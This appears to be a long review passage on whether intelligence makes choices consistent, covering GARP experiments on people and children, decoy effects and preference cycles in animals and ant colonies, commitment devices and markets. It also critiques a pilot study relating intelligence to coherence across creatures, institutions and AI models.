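Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with wealth, using the score of whoever managed each household's finances. Their main analysis covered 517 households. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more wealth. The association hardly changed when they controlled for past income, attitudes to risk or conscientiousness.

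They conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside it. This is plausible, but people reported their own wealth and the estimates are imprecise. Wealth could also improve this ability rather than result from it, since people with more money to manage get more practice at dividing it between investments.

### Consistency and reasoning tests

The Dutch study is weaker evidence about intelligence than about education or income, because its panel members had never taken a full IQ test. Some had taken a short version of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, but their scores were so similar that the researchers couldn't use them.

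The researchers had usable Cognitive Reflection Test scores for 467 participants. The test has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Test scores had a correlation of 0.19 with consistency, which means the two shared about 4% of their variance. If both measures followed bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people would also be the more consistent one about 56% of the time.

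Stephen Burks and colleagues found a similar link in 2009 using the IQ of trainee truck drivers in the United States. The trainees made lists of choices, for example between a fixed payment later and a payment today that rose with each line. Someone who takes $80 today over the later payment should also take $90 today, so a consistent person switches at most once on each list. According to Choi and colleagues, the correlation between IQ and avoiding extra switches was about 0.22.

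A newer experiment found less evidence of this link. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China seven Raven's puzzles and a 22-round task much like the Dutch one. People who solved more puzzles did not have significantly better efficiency scores, but they were significantly better at avoiding plainly bad choices.

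Suppose a participant could have up to 100 points in the blue account or up to 50 in the red one, or any mixture in between. She puts 20 in blue and 40 in red, which gives her an even chance of winning 20 or 40. For the same budget, she could have put 60 in blue and 20 in red and had an even chance of winning 20 or 60. Nobody who wants more money should choose the first option, whatever they think of risk. But GARP treats points in blue and points in red as different goods, like apples and bread, so it allows her to prefer red. A participant who put everything in the blue account in every round would get a perfect score for consistency, even though blue was often the worse deal.

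In this experiment, then, intelligence more clearly helped people see that they were giving money away than it helped them avoid contradictions. Seven puzzles are only a rough measure of intelligence, though, so its true link with consistency may be stronger than it looked.

### Children choosing snacks

Reasoning ability improves a great deal during childhood, so if consistency depended closely on it, consistency should improve too. *GARP for Kids* tested this on pupils in Oregon and on economics undergraduates. Each participant circled their favourite bundle on each of eleven lists. A bundle might be three bags of crisps and two boxes of juice. Participants then received their choice from one of the lists.

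The table also gives results for simulated random choices weighted toward popular bundles. The highest possible number of violations was eleven.

| Group | People | Average violations | No violations | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| About 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choice | – | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

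Children became much more consistent between 7 and 11, but undergraduates were only about as consistent as the 11-year-olds, even though they were older and had got into university. Even the youngest children's choices were far from random. Among the 37 children aged 11 whose mathematics scores were available, those with higher scores made somewhat fewer contradictory choices, but the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation, and a relationship that weak could easily have been due to chance.

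The researchers warn that the test may have been too easy to distinguish older children from adults. An 11-year-old choosing between two familiar snacks, with no arithmetic to do, may already be about as consistent as anyone gets. The result suggests that choosing consistently between familiar things takes only modest reasoning ability, and that more intelligence might help mainly when the options are unfamiliar or complicated.

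### Intelligence and patience

Researchers have studied patience more often than consistency. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and how steeply people discounted delayed rewards. More intelligent people tended to be more willing to wait, but intelligence explained only about 5% of the variation in discounting. The link was weaker in studies where chance determined whether participants received a reward or which of their choices counted.

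Someone can be impatient and still keep to every plan, so the correlation between patience and intelligence doesn't show that more intelligent people are more likely to do what they planned.

### Mistakes that look like impatience

Some of the apparent link between intelligence and patience may come from mistakes. Suppose Anna and Ben each make ten choices between $100 in a month and a smaller sum today, and both prefer to wait in the same eight. Anna answers accurately and waits eight times. Ben finds the questions confusing and gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. On average, he waits in six of the eight cases where he wants to and 0.5 of the two where he doesn't, for a total of 6.5. An experimenter would conclude that Ben is less patient than Anna.

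If the experimenter had offered larger sums today, Anna and Ben might have wanted to wait in only two of the ten cases. Anna would then wait twice and Ben 3.5 times on average, so Ben would look more patient. Mistakes move a person's total towards five out of ten, so whether they make that person look patient or impatient depends on which choices the experimenter offered.

Ola Andersson and colleagues showed the same problem for risk in 2016. Earlier studies had often found that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. Andersson's group used two sets of gambles. Mistakes would make people look too cautious in the first set and too bold in the second. People with lower ability seemed more averse to risk in the first set and less averse in the second. Ability predicted how often people made mistakes. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*,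 a meta-analysis, also concludes that the reported links between ability and risk preferences are spurious.

It doesn't follow that the whole correlation with patience is also spurious, but to measure it properly, experimenters need lists in which mistakes can make people look either more or less patient.

Mistakes also complicate the results on consistency, because a GARP test counts them as contradictions and people who make fewer of them score better. But Ben's goals are as stable as Anna's. He contradicts himself because he is bad at translating what he wants into answers on an unfamiliar task. Practice alone can reduce such mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that the average index rose from 0.967 in the first half of their task to 0.981 in the second, and the participants can't have become more intelligent between the halves. If most of the link between intelligence and consistency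 comes from mistakes like Ben's, more intelligent people are better at carrying out their preferences but may not have more stable ones.

### Biases that intelligence hardly reduces

Intelligence does much less to prevent some other kinds of inconsistency. The clearest case the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have found is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour one's own side.

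In one experiment, American students read about a German car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles, and said whether the United States should ban it. Other students read that an American car was just as dangerous, and said whether Germany should ban it. About three-quarters of the first group wanted to ban the German car, but only about half of the second group thought Germany should ban the American one. Students with higher SAT scores were about as biased as the rest. In another study, smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is dangerous, and cognitive ability again made little difference to the size of such biases.

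Students are a selected group with a fairly narrow range of ability, which makes any correlation with intelligence look weaker. But the same students' scores did predict how well they did on some other reasoning problems, so the narrow range is not the whole explanation.

A better explanation, from Stanovich and West, is that intelligence helps people correct a biased answer only if they notice that it needs correcting. More intelligent people are more likely to give the same answer to two versions of a problem that differ only in wording when they see both, but intelligence often makes little or no difference when each person sees just one. For example, a student who reads only about a German car has no cue that she would judge an American car more leniently.

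GARP experiments present similar choices within a few minutes, so they give an intelligent person an unusually good chance to notice contradictions. In ordinary life, she may judge a scandal in her own party in March and a similar one in the other party in October, and never compare the two judgements. The experiments may therefore overestimate how much intelligence helps people be consistent in ordinary life.

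Myside bias can be consistent with coherent goals. Someone who most wants her side to win might serve that goal well by excusing her own party and attacking the other. Her goals conflict only if she also wants to apply the same standard to everyone, as most people say they do.

### The same shoppers in an experiment and a supermarket

If consistency were a general ability, people who chose consistently in an experiment should also shop consistently. Chen and colleagues could check this because their 1,055 participants were regular customers of a chain with more than 400 supermarkets. The researchers had records of the prices and quantities of the meat and vegetables each person bought over 24 months, so they could apply the GARP test to these purchases as well.

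The average efficiency index was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people's scores for dividing tokens between accounts in the experiment were essentially uncorrelated with their scores for buying food. The same was true of three other measures of how badly people violate GARP.

Consistency carried over better between tasks of the same type. Another 302 customers did three tasks in random order on the same kind of screen. They divided tokens between two risky accounts, money between themselves and a stranger, and a budget between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their consistency scores on these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. For supermarket purchases, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.17 between pairs of foods and from 0.11 to 0.19 between pairs of years.

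The low correlations between years are a reason for caution. If a person's supermarket score in one two-year period poorly predicts their score in another, the measure is noisy and can't correlate strongly with anything. By a standard rule, its highest possible correlation with a perfect test of the same ability is the square root of its correlation between periods, here about 0.4. In a sample this large, a strong link between the two settings would still have been visible, but noise could have hidden a weak one.

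The shoppers also had good reasons to change what they bought. They bought relatively more vegetables in spring, when many vegetables are at their best, and chose differently at mealtimes and when there were discounts. A family that eats more greens in April than in November may look inconsistent on a test that assumes fixed tastes.

In the supermarket, people who shopped more often chose more consistently, but people who solved more Raven's puzzles did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of skills rather than a single one. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Dutch experiment measures an ability that applies across many areas of life, though the supermarket and Dutch results do not contradict each other. Dividing points between risky accounts is much more like managing savings than buying dinner, so a skill that helps with both accounts and savings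 could explain the Dutch result on wealth.

### Few contradictions and one overriding goal

The correlations of about 0.2 in the Dutch and trucking studies suggest that intelligent people contradict themselves slightly less in unfamiliar choices about money. They do not show that intelligence gives people one overriding goal, because a GARP test does not measure how many things a person cares about. Someone who cares about her children, her garden, her friends and a dozen other things can easily pass if she trades them off the same way each time. Her utility function would have many parts, none of them dominant.

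A person can also pass by following a simple rule. The researchers who tested the children first tried the experiment on economics lecturers and graduate students, many of whom recognized the test. Most of them chose as much as they could of one snack and none of the other, knowing this would keep them from violating GARP. Their choices looked like those of people who care only about crisps or only about juice, but they explained afterwards that avoiding embarrassment had mattered more to them than getting the snacks they liked.

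Less expert participants may use rules too. In the Chinese experiments, about a quarter of the 302 customers usually chose an option near the middle when the two accounts offered similar rates. People who did this with risky accounts were more than twice as likely as others to do it when sharing money with a stranger. Similar choices across tasks may therefore partly reflect a habit in how people answer a certain kind of question, rather than a stable set of values.

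Conversely, someone with an overriding goal might do badly on the test. A mathematician who has worked on the same problem for twenty years, and thinks about little else, may not care whether she gets crisps or juice. She may circle whatever she sees first, and her choices would then contradict each other.

In the Dutch data, a household whose financial manager scored one standard deviation higher on consistency was 4.7 percentage points more likely to own its home. Dutch tax law treats homeowners generously, so buying a house was often a good financial decision. It was also the common choice, made by about 69% of the households in the sample.

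## Consistency of choice across species and in insect colonies

Intelligence makes at most a small difference to how consistently people choose, but people differ much less in intelligence than species do. If intelligence makes choices consistent, monkeys should choose more consistently than bees, and bees more consistently than an organism with no brain. Biologists have tested all three, and the results don't follow this order neatly.

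### Decoys and preference cycles

Most of the tests look for one of two contradictions. One is a preference cycle, like the academic's in the money pump. The other is a decoy effect, in which adding a poor option changes how often the animal chooses each of two better ones.

Suppose half of a café's customers buy a small coffee and half buy a large one. The café then adds a third cup that is smaller than the large one but costs more. Now 10% of customers buy the new cup, 60% buy the large and 30% buy the small. Fixed values for the two original cups can't explain this shift, because neither cup has changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe two rules for such cases. The stricter rule requires the ratio between the original options to stay the same, so 45% of customers should now buy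 each. The weaker rule, regularity, requires only that neither original option become more popular. The café's 60% and 30% split breaks both rules, whereas a split of 48% and 42% would break only the stricter one.

The simplest organism known to show a decoy effect is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell without neurons. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, offered it foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which damages it. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that the slime moulds chose a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture in bright light about equally often. When the experimenters added a 1% mixture in the dark, few chose it, but about 80% went to the 3% mixture and 20% to the 5% one. The slime moulds' choices between pairs of foods formed no cycles.

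The decoy effect occurs in organisms with and without brains. Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, list humans, bees, birds and individual ants among those that show it. Hemingway (2021) adds frogs and fish, but notes that the conditions that produce the effect are still poorly understood.

Cycles seem to be less common. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir reported them in some honeybees choosing between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. In 2001 Thomas Waite tested gray jays with raisins inside tubes, where going deeper presumably feels more dangerous to a bird. All the jays preferred one raisin 28 cm inside a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred one at 28 cm to three at 56 cm. A jay would choose this way if it ignored a difference of one raisin but not a difference of two.

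The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, can also choose in a cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports such a cycle among three odours. The researchers ruled out the possibility that it came from combining the choices of worms that were each consistent but had different preferences. Such a group can produce a cycle. If a third of the worms ranked the odours A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds would prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

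Other animals pass the same kind of test. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no cycles when mice chose between rewards of different sizes or probabilities. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male flies' preferences among types of female formed a consistent ranking, and that following it gave the males more offspring. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males without a cycle. That is only six more than we would expect if the fish chose at random, because three choices between pairs can turn out in eight ways and only two of them are cycles.

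Capuchin monkeys have taken a test much closer to the ones economists give people. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported teaching a few capuchins to trade tokens for food, then making one food cheaper and adjusting the monkeys' budgets. For example, a monkey that spent 12 tokens on six pieces of apple and six of jelly could buy the same food for 9 tokens after the price of apple halved. If it was given 9 tokens and bought less apple than before, it would violate GARP. The monkeys bought more of whichever food had become cheaper, as consistent buyers should.

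The monkeys did less well with gambles. Two experimenters each gave one or two pieces of apple with equal probability. One showed the monkey a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the first experimenter about 70% of the time. Chen and his co-authors interpreted this as human-like loss aversion. Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected in 2008 that the monkeys might have disliked the extra delay while an experimenter removed a piece.

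### Ant colonies that choose better than single ants

When a colony of the ant *Temnothorax curvispinosus* loses its nest, scouts look for a new one and lead nestmates to sites they accept. The colony moves once enough ants have gathered at one site. In *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested whether a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, could change the colony's choice. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, 26 colonies chose between two nests, each better than the other in one respect. The colonies split roughly equally between the two, and adding a decoy nest made no detectable difference.

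In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave a similar choice to whole colonies and to lone ants. The decoy changed the lone ants' preference between the two good nests but not the colonies'.

This is probably because most ants in a colony visit only one site, so they have nothing to compare it with. Suppose that 60% of scouts would accept nest A and 50% would accept nest B. If 30 scouts visit each, 18 accept A and 15 accept B. If some scouts go to a third nest instead, leaving 20 to visit each of A and B, 12 accept A and 10 accept B, which is the same 6 to 5 ratio. Each ant that accepts a nest brings others, who may bring more, so a small early lead can grow into a decision for the whole colony. A lone ant has to visit all three nests herself, so her view of one can affect her view of another.

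Ants don't have to report how good a nest is for their colony to choose the better one. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, show that yes-or-no responses are enough if individuals have different standards, because a better option satisfies more individuals. Robinson, Franks and colleagues also found that a rule of accepting any nest above a threshold could explain colonies' choices, though they could not rule out that individual ants compare the nests they visit one after another.

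Colonies have other advantages over lone ants. Science News reported on an experiment in which ants chose among four good nests and four poor ones. Lone ants chose a good nest only half the time, no better than chance. In colonies, each ant visited only one or two nests, and the group found a good one. Lone ants also took longer to choose between similar nests than between different ones, according to *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants*. This is a poor use of time, since choosing the slightly worse of two similar nests does little harm. Colonies decided faster when the nests were similar.

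Whether a colony does better than a single ant depends on the problem. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices* describes a task in which single ants did better than colonies, so colonies may not be more consistent simply because they are more intelligent.

*Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that ant workers rarely make such decisions alone and did not evolve to do so. Testing an isolated worker may therefore be more like testing one part of a brain than testing a whole animal.

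Spreading a decision over many parts doesn't guarantee consistency. A slime mould, like an ant colony, has no central decision-maker. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes how each part of it pulses faster near food and slower in light, and how neighbouring parts alter each other's rhythms. A decoy in one place might therefore affect how the cell responds in another, whereas a scout ant can judge a nest before meeting any ant that has seen a different one. Even ant colonies avoid decoy effects only in some situations, according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*.

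### When a contradiction is not a mistake

In 2006 the biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three meanings of "rational". Psychologists and philosophers usually mean that a belief or action results from reasoning. Economists mean that choices are consistent enough to maximize something, whatever process produces them. Biologists mean that behaviour maximizes fitness in the conditions where it evolved. An ant colony's choice of nest can be rational in the economist's sense although no ant has reasoned about it. A person who carefully plans to have no children may be rational in the first two senses but not in the biologist's.

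Tests for decoy effects and cycles use the economist's meaning of rationality, but they assume that the chooser's needs stay the same. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her irrational, because her needs changed between choices. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. If the options are foods, trying them may change how hungry the animal is.

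To test this, Schuck-Paim and colleagues let starlings choose between five units of food after 10 seconds and two units after 4 seconds. A one-minute wait followed each trial, so the larger reward provided about 4.3 units a minute and the smaller about 1.9. The two decoys were inferior options. The first, five units after 20 seconds, still provided about 3.8 units a minute, while the second, one unit after 4 seconds, provided only 0.9, so birds trained with the first decoy ate more.

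Starlings that ate less during training tended to prefer the larger reward more strongly, which looked like a decoy effect. The difference disappeared when the experimenters gave extra food to equalize how much the birds ate. Extra food could also shift the birds' preferences when there was no decoy. These groups had only six birds each, so the experimenters could have missed a small decoy effect. In an earlier experiment, Bateson (2002) found no cycles and no violations of regularity in starlings, but a third option did change the ratio between their first and second choices.

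Food may also explain another of Waite's results. He gave some gray jays repeated choices between one raisin and three at the same distance, and gave others two identical options of one raisin each. Later, the second group was more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins. Waite thought the earlier options had affected how the birds judged the later ones. But the first group had already collected about 62 raisins and the second only about 25, so the second group had more reason to take a risk.

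Hunger is a much less natural explanation for the lone ants, because they were choosing nests rather than food. It also doesn't explain why a slime mould's preference would change after one encounter with a poor food that it hardly eats. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim to explain every inconsistency.

Even with constant needs, the best choice can depend on what will be available next. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that an animal that gains food as fast as possible can have cyclic preferences if foods may vanish or reappear. A simplified case with three foods shows how this could happen:

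| Food | Value | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it vanishes if left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose no other food will turn up all afternoon. Given A and B, the animal should eat A, and given B and C, it should eat B, because in each case the food it leaves will vanish before it finishes. But given A and C, it should eat C first, because A will still be there two minutes later and the animal will get a total of 4 instead of 3. An observer who records only the first food it takes will see it choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

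The contradiction disappears if we treat "C and then A" as one option, just as a week in Paris followed by a flight home can be one option. But researchers who explain a cycle this way have to show that the animal's foods come and go as they assume, or did while its habits evolved.

Habits that work well in the wild can cause losses in an experiment. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings preferred an option that provided food less often but told them early whether food was coming, although they couldn't use the information. In the wild, an animal that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else. The birds understood the odds, since when they could choose directly between the signals, they strongly preferred the one that guaranteed food and usually avoided the one that meant none. If they wanted food, their choice was irrational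 in the economist's sense, but the habit behind it is probably rational in the biologist's sense.

### A ranking of 60 creatures, institutions and AI models

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. To test this, he asked 14 scientists he knew to help with a small pilot study. Four of them compiled a list of 60 organisms, well-known people, institutions and AI models. Five people, including one of the four, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

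He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, he randomized the starting order, and no participant ranked both intelligence and coherence. Within each group (living creatures, institutions and AI models), the entities with higher average rankings for intelligence had lower ones for coherence. AI models were also ranked much less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence.

The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein says the negative relation between the two was large compared with the uncertainty in the average rankings, but that the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the judges were measuring. Averaging the rankings reduces random errors but not errors that most judges share.

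The judges could easily share the error of mistaking simple behaviour for coherence. They were asked how well each entity's behaviour could be explained as optimizing one fixed utility function. Taken literally, this gives every entity a perfect score, so they must have used some other standard. An obvious candidate is how easily they could describe the behaviour. A thermostat seems to have the single goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but it will let the room get cold if a lamp beside it warms its sensor. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises the related possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that people don't understand.

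More capable agents also have more ways to make visible mistakes. A woman can save for ten years and then lose the money on a bad investment. A mouse can't do anything like this, but that doesn't show that its goals are more coherent. A fair comparison would need to give both a similar number of chances to contradict themselves, just as a GARP test needs budgets that cross.

The list of institutions has a further problem, because the people who made it probably thought of famous ones. If either clever staff or unusually consistent aims can make an organization famous, listing only famous organizations could create a negative relation between the two, as selecting students did at the imaginary college. The same problem applies to the list of well-known people, and the participant who made that list was also reluctant to name anyone of low intelligence. Fame is a less convincing explanation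 for the result among animals.

Sohl-Dickstein recommends replacing the judgements with measurements. For living things, he suggests estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as time or food, they spend on activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction. This measure would be more objective, but it would count the childless mathematician's decades of work on one problem as incoherence.

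Experiments on choice provide a better check on his hypothesis, and they don't support a steady decline in coherence as intelligence rises. Slime moulds and worms contradict themselves in some of the ways people do, and mice and capuchins have passed tests that some bees failed. Nor do the experiments show a steady rise. The species faced different tasks, and researchers may be keener to publish a surprising contradiction than a dull success. The ants are stronger evidence that something other than intelligence matters, because colonies and lone workers of the same species faced the same nests, and the workers' consistency depended on whether they were choosing together. (Whether an incoherent agent could still be dangerous is a separate question.)

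MacLean and colleagues gave one test of self-control to dozens of species, but nobody has yet done the same for consistent choice. Such a test would have to keep the animals equally hungry, use options that matter to each species, and repeat the choices often enough to distinguish a real cycle of preferences from a few careless mistakes.

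## How institutions, tools and rules make people more consistent

Ant colonies can choose between nests more consistently than lone ants do, and people may also owe some of their consistency to the institutions and tools around them. For example, a worker's employer deducts her pension contribution before paying her, and her calendar reminds her of a meeting she had forgotten. She appears to save steadily and keep her promises. We can't tell from watching her how much of this she would do without help, but experimenters can test the effect of a support by giving it to some people and not others.

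### Savings accounts that lock

People who expect their preferences to reverse have a reason to restrict their own later choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether they would do so with real money. A rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or a total they had set themselves. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the only reason to prefer it was the restriction. 202 clients (28%) opened one, nearly half of them to save for a celebration such as Christmas. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future in an earlier survey were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, while the same pattern made no clear difference among men.

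After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group offered the locked account than in a control group. That is about 80% of what clients had held at the start, and the average includes people who turned the account down. But the estimate is imprecise. Another group received only a visit encouraging them to save in their ordinary accounts, and the difference in average savings growth between that group and the one offered the locked account could have been due to chance. The offer more clearly increased the number of people who saved more than before.

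About half of those who opened the account never added to their first deposit, so only about one in seven of the people offered the account made further deposits. When 110 accounts reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money locked up for another term. Some of them probably had only the minimum deposit of 100 pesos in the account, and may have left it there more out of indifference than enthusiasm.

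### Automatic saving and deadlines

In 2004, Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described a gentler arrangement, in which American employees agreed in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement savings. Nobody had to give up pay they were already receiving. According to Ashraf and colleagues, employees in the plan went from saving 3.5% of their income to 13.6% over 40 months. Thaler and Benartzi hadn't assigned people to the plan at random, so those who joined may have been keener to save than the rest. Still, they typically stayed in the plan when their pay rose, although they were free to leave. The plan probably worked mainly because leaving took some effort, so the procrastination that usually prevents people from saving kept them in it.

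The evidence that deadlines help is weaker than many people think. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported an experiment in which people had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. Some had only a final deadline, some could set earlier ones for themselves, and some were given evenly spaced deadlines. Many people set themselves early deadlines, which helped somewhat, but people with imposed deadlines did best. This seemed to show that people know they need deadlines but don't set them very well.

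Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 people and twice the pay. Over 90% of those who could set early deadlines did so for the first two texts. But the groups did not differ detectably in how many errors they found, how late they were or how much they earned. An earlier run with 120 people gave the same result. Neither was an exact copy, because the original instructions no longer existed and people worked on a computer. Many participants also dropped out, and even people with evenly spaced deadlines submitted only 52% of the texts.

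Deadlines can also do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 experiment by Nicholas Burger and colleagues, who paid people $95 for completing 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded with only the final deadline. About 40% succeeded when they also had to complete roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks, perhaps because they could no longer make up for a bad week. So far, experiments provide clearer evidence that people want deadlines than that deadlines help them.

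### Contracts that people break

Many people turn down chances to commit themselves. Nearly three-quarters of the Philippine clients refused a free lock on their savings. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2010 that only 11% of smokers accepted an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Some who refuse may not foresee that they will change their minds. Others may reasonably want to keep the money available in case a child falls ill.

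A contract can also hurt someone who partly foresees her present bias but underestimates it. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort on the day she does it and brings a benefit worth 11 units later. She counts later benefits and penalties at 0.7 of their value, but believes the figure is 0.8. She expects to avoid the task, since 0.8 × 11 is only 8.8. She therefore signs a contract with a later penalty of 2 for not doing it, which she expects will make the task seem worth 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. When the day comes, it seems worth only 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, so she doesn't do it and has to pay the penalty. A penalty of 4 would have been enough to make her do the task. Someone unaware of her bias would have avoided the penalty because she would not have signed the contract.

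In a 2020 study by Anett John, also from the Philippines, bank clients promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 55% of the people who signed a contract broke it. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

### What experience in a market changes

Markets might make people more consistent without anyone deciding to bind themselves, because inconsistent choices cost traders money. In 2003, the economist John List tested this by studying the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. At a sports card show, he gave people one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning the souvenir made no difference, about half should have swapped. Nearly half of the professional dealers did, but fewer than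 a quarter of the ordinary visitors did.

In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, List found that experience with cards reduced the effect only in people who traded a lot. Experience doesn't remove every inconsistency. List found that when each dealer saw only one of two sets of cards, dealers could value a good set more highly than the same set with a few worse cards added.

People who don't get attached to things may be more likely to become dealers. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to avoid this problem by studying 6- to 18-year-olds at a shopping mall, using the snack choices from *GARP for Kids*. Of those who already traded sports cards, 66% made no contradictory choices, compared with 34% of the others. The experimenters then gave some of the non-traders about $25 worth of cards, depending on the hour they had arrived. Nearly all of those who came back seven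 months later had traded with the cards.

On the second test, these new traders averaged 2.9 violations, while children who had received no cards and stayed out of the market averaged 3.8, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the children, List and Millimet estimate that trading led to nearly four fewer violations among new traders. That estimate is much larger than the raw gap, so it depends heavily on the adjustments. It is also based on a small sample, since only 104 of the original 277 children returned. In the published version, with more than 800 participants, List and Millimet still conclude that markets make people's preferences more consistent. That would be surprising, because trading cards would have improved choices about sweets, while the Chinese shoppers' consistency hardly carried over from an experiment to a supermarket.

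### Orderly markets with disorderly traders

A market can also produce an orderly outcome without making its traders more consistent. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with computer programs that made random offers. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a market with six buyers and six sellers. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the goods were worth to it. The programs had no memory and did not learn or look for a good deal. Their only rule was never to offer a price that would lose them money. Their trades still produced about 99% of the possible gains, roughly the same as in a market of business students.

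A small example shows how random offers can do well. Suppose a chair is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to a second, and one seller's chair costs 2 while another's costs 8. The largest possible total gain is 8, which happens when the first buyer gets the cheaper chair and nobody else trades. If the second buyer gets the cheaper chair and the first then buys the expensive one, the gains are 4 and 2, or 75% of the maximum. But the first buyer bids a random amount up to 10 and the second a random amount up to 6, so the first buyer bids higher 70% of the time, and the highest bid trades first. This makes the better trade more likely, even though neither buyer is trying to bring it about.

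The rule against losses matters too. Without it, the buyer who values a chair at 6 might buy the one that costs 8, which would reduce the total gain by 2. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, reports that random traders without the rule achieved about 90% or less of the possible gains.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute how much the market contributes. Gode and Sunder had claimed that prices in their random markets approached the level economic theory predicts. Gjerstad and Shachat found that these prices varied about five times as much as prices in markets with human traders. The range narrowed somewhat during each trading period, then widened again at the start of the next.

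Gode and Sunder also treated the rule against losses as part of the market, like a limit on what traders can spend. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that a market's organizers can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but they can't know what the goods are worth to her, so she has to refuse bad deals herself. This objection is convincing. It shows that traders need some sense, though a market can still work well when they have very little.

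List and Millimet studied markets where all the buyers were children who had made contradictory choices. After a few rounds, prices were close to what theory predicts and the trades were efficient. But the sellers took most of the gains, whereas experienced and consistent children got a more equal share. Someone who saw only the prices would have thought the buyers were consistent, even though their inconsistency was costing them money.

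An efficient market also has no goal of its own. If buyers started wanting umbrellas instead of chairs, people would soon be trading umbrellas just as efficiently.

### Notebooks, routines and other people

The philosopher Andy Clark discussed the random traders in *Being There* (1997) and argued that much of what looks like individual reasoning depends on the structure around people. He drew on a suggestion by Debra Satz and John Ferejohn that theories of rational choice work best where people have the least freedom. A firm in a competitive market must make a profit or close, whatever its managers are thinking, but voters face no similar pressure to be consistent.

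In 1998, Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They made the bolder claim that the notebook should count as part of Otto's mind, because it does for him what memory does for other people.

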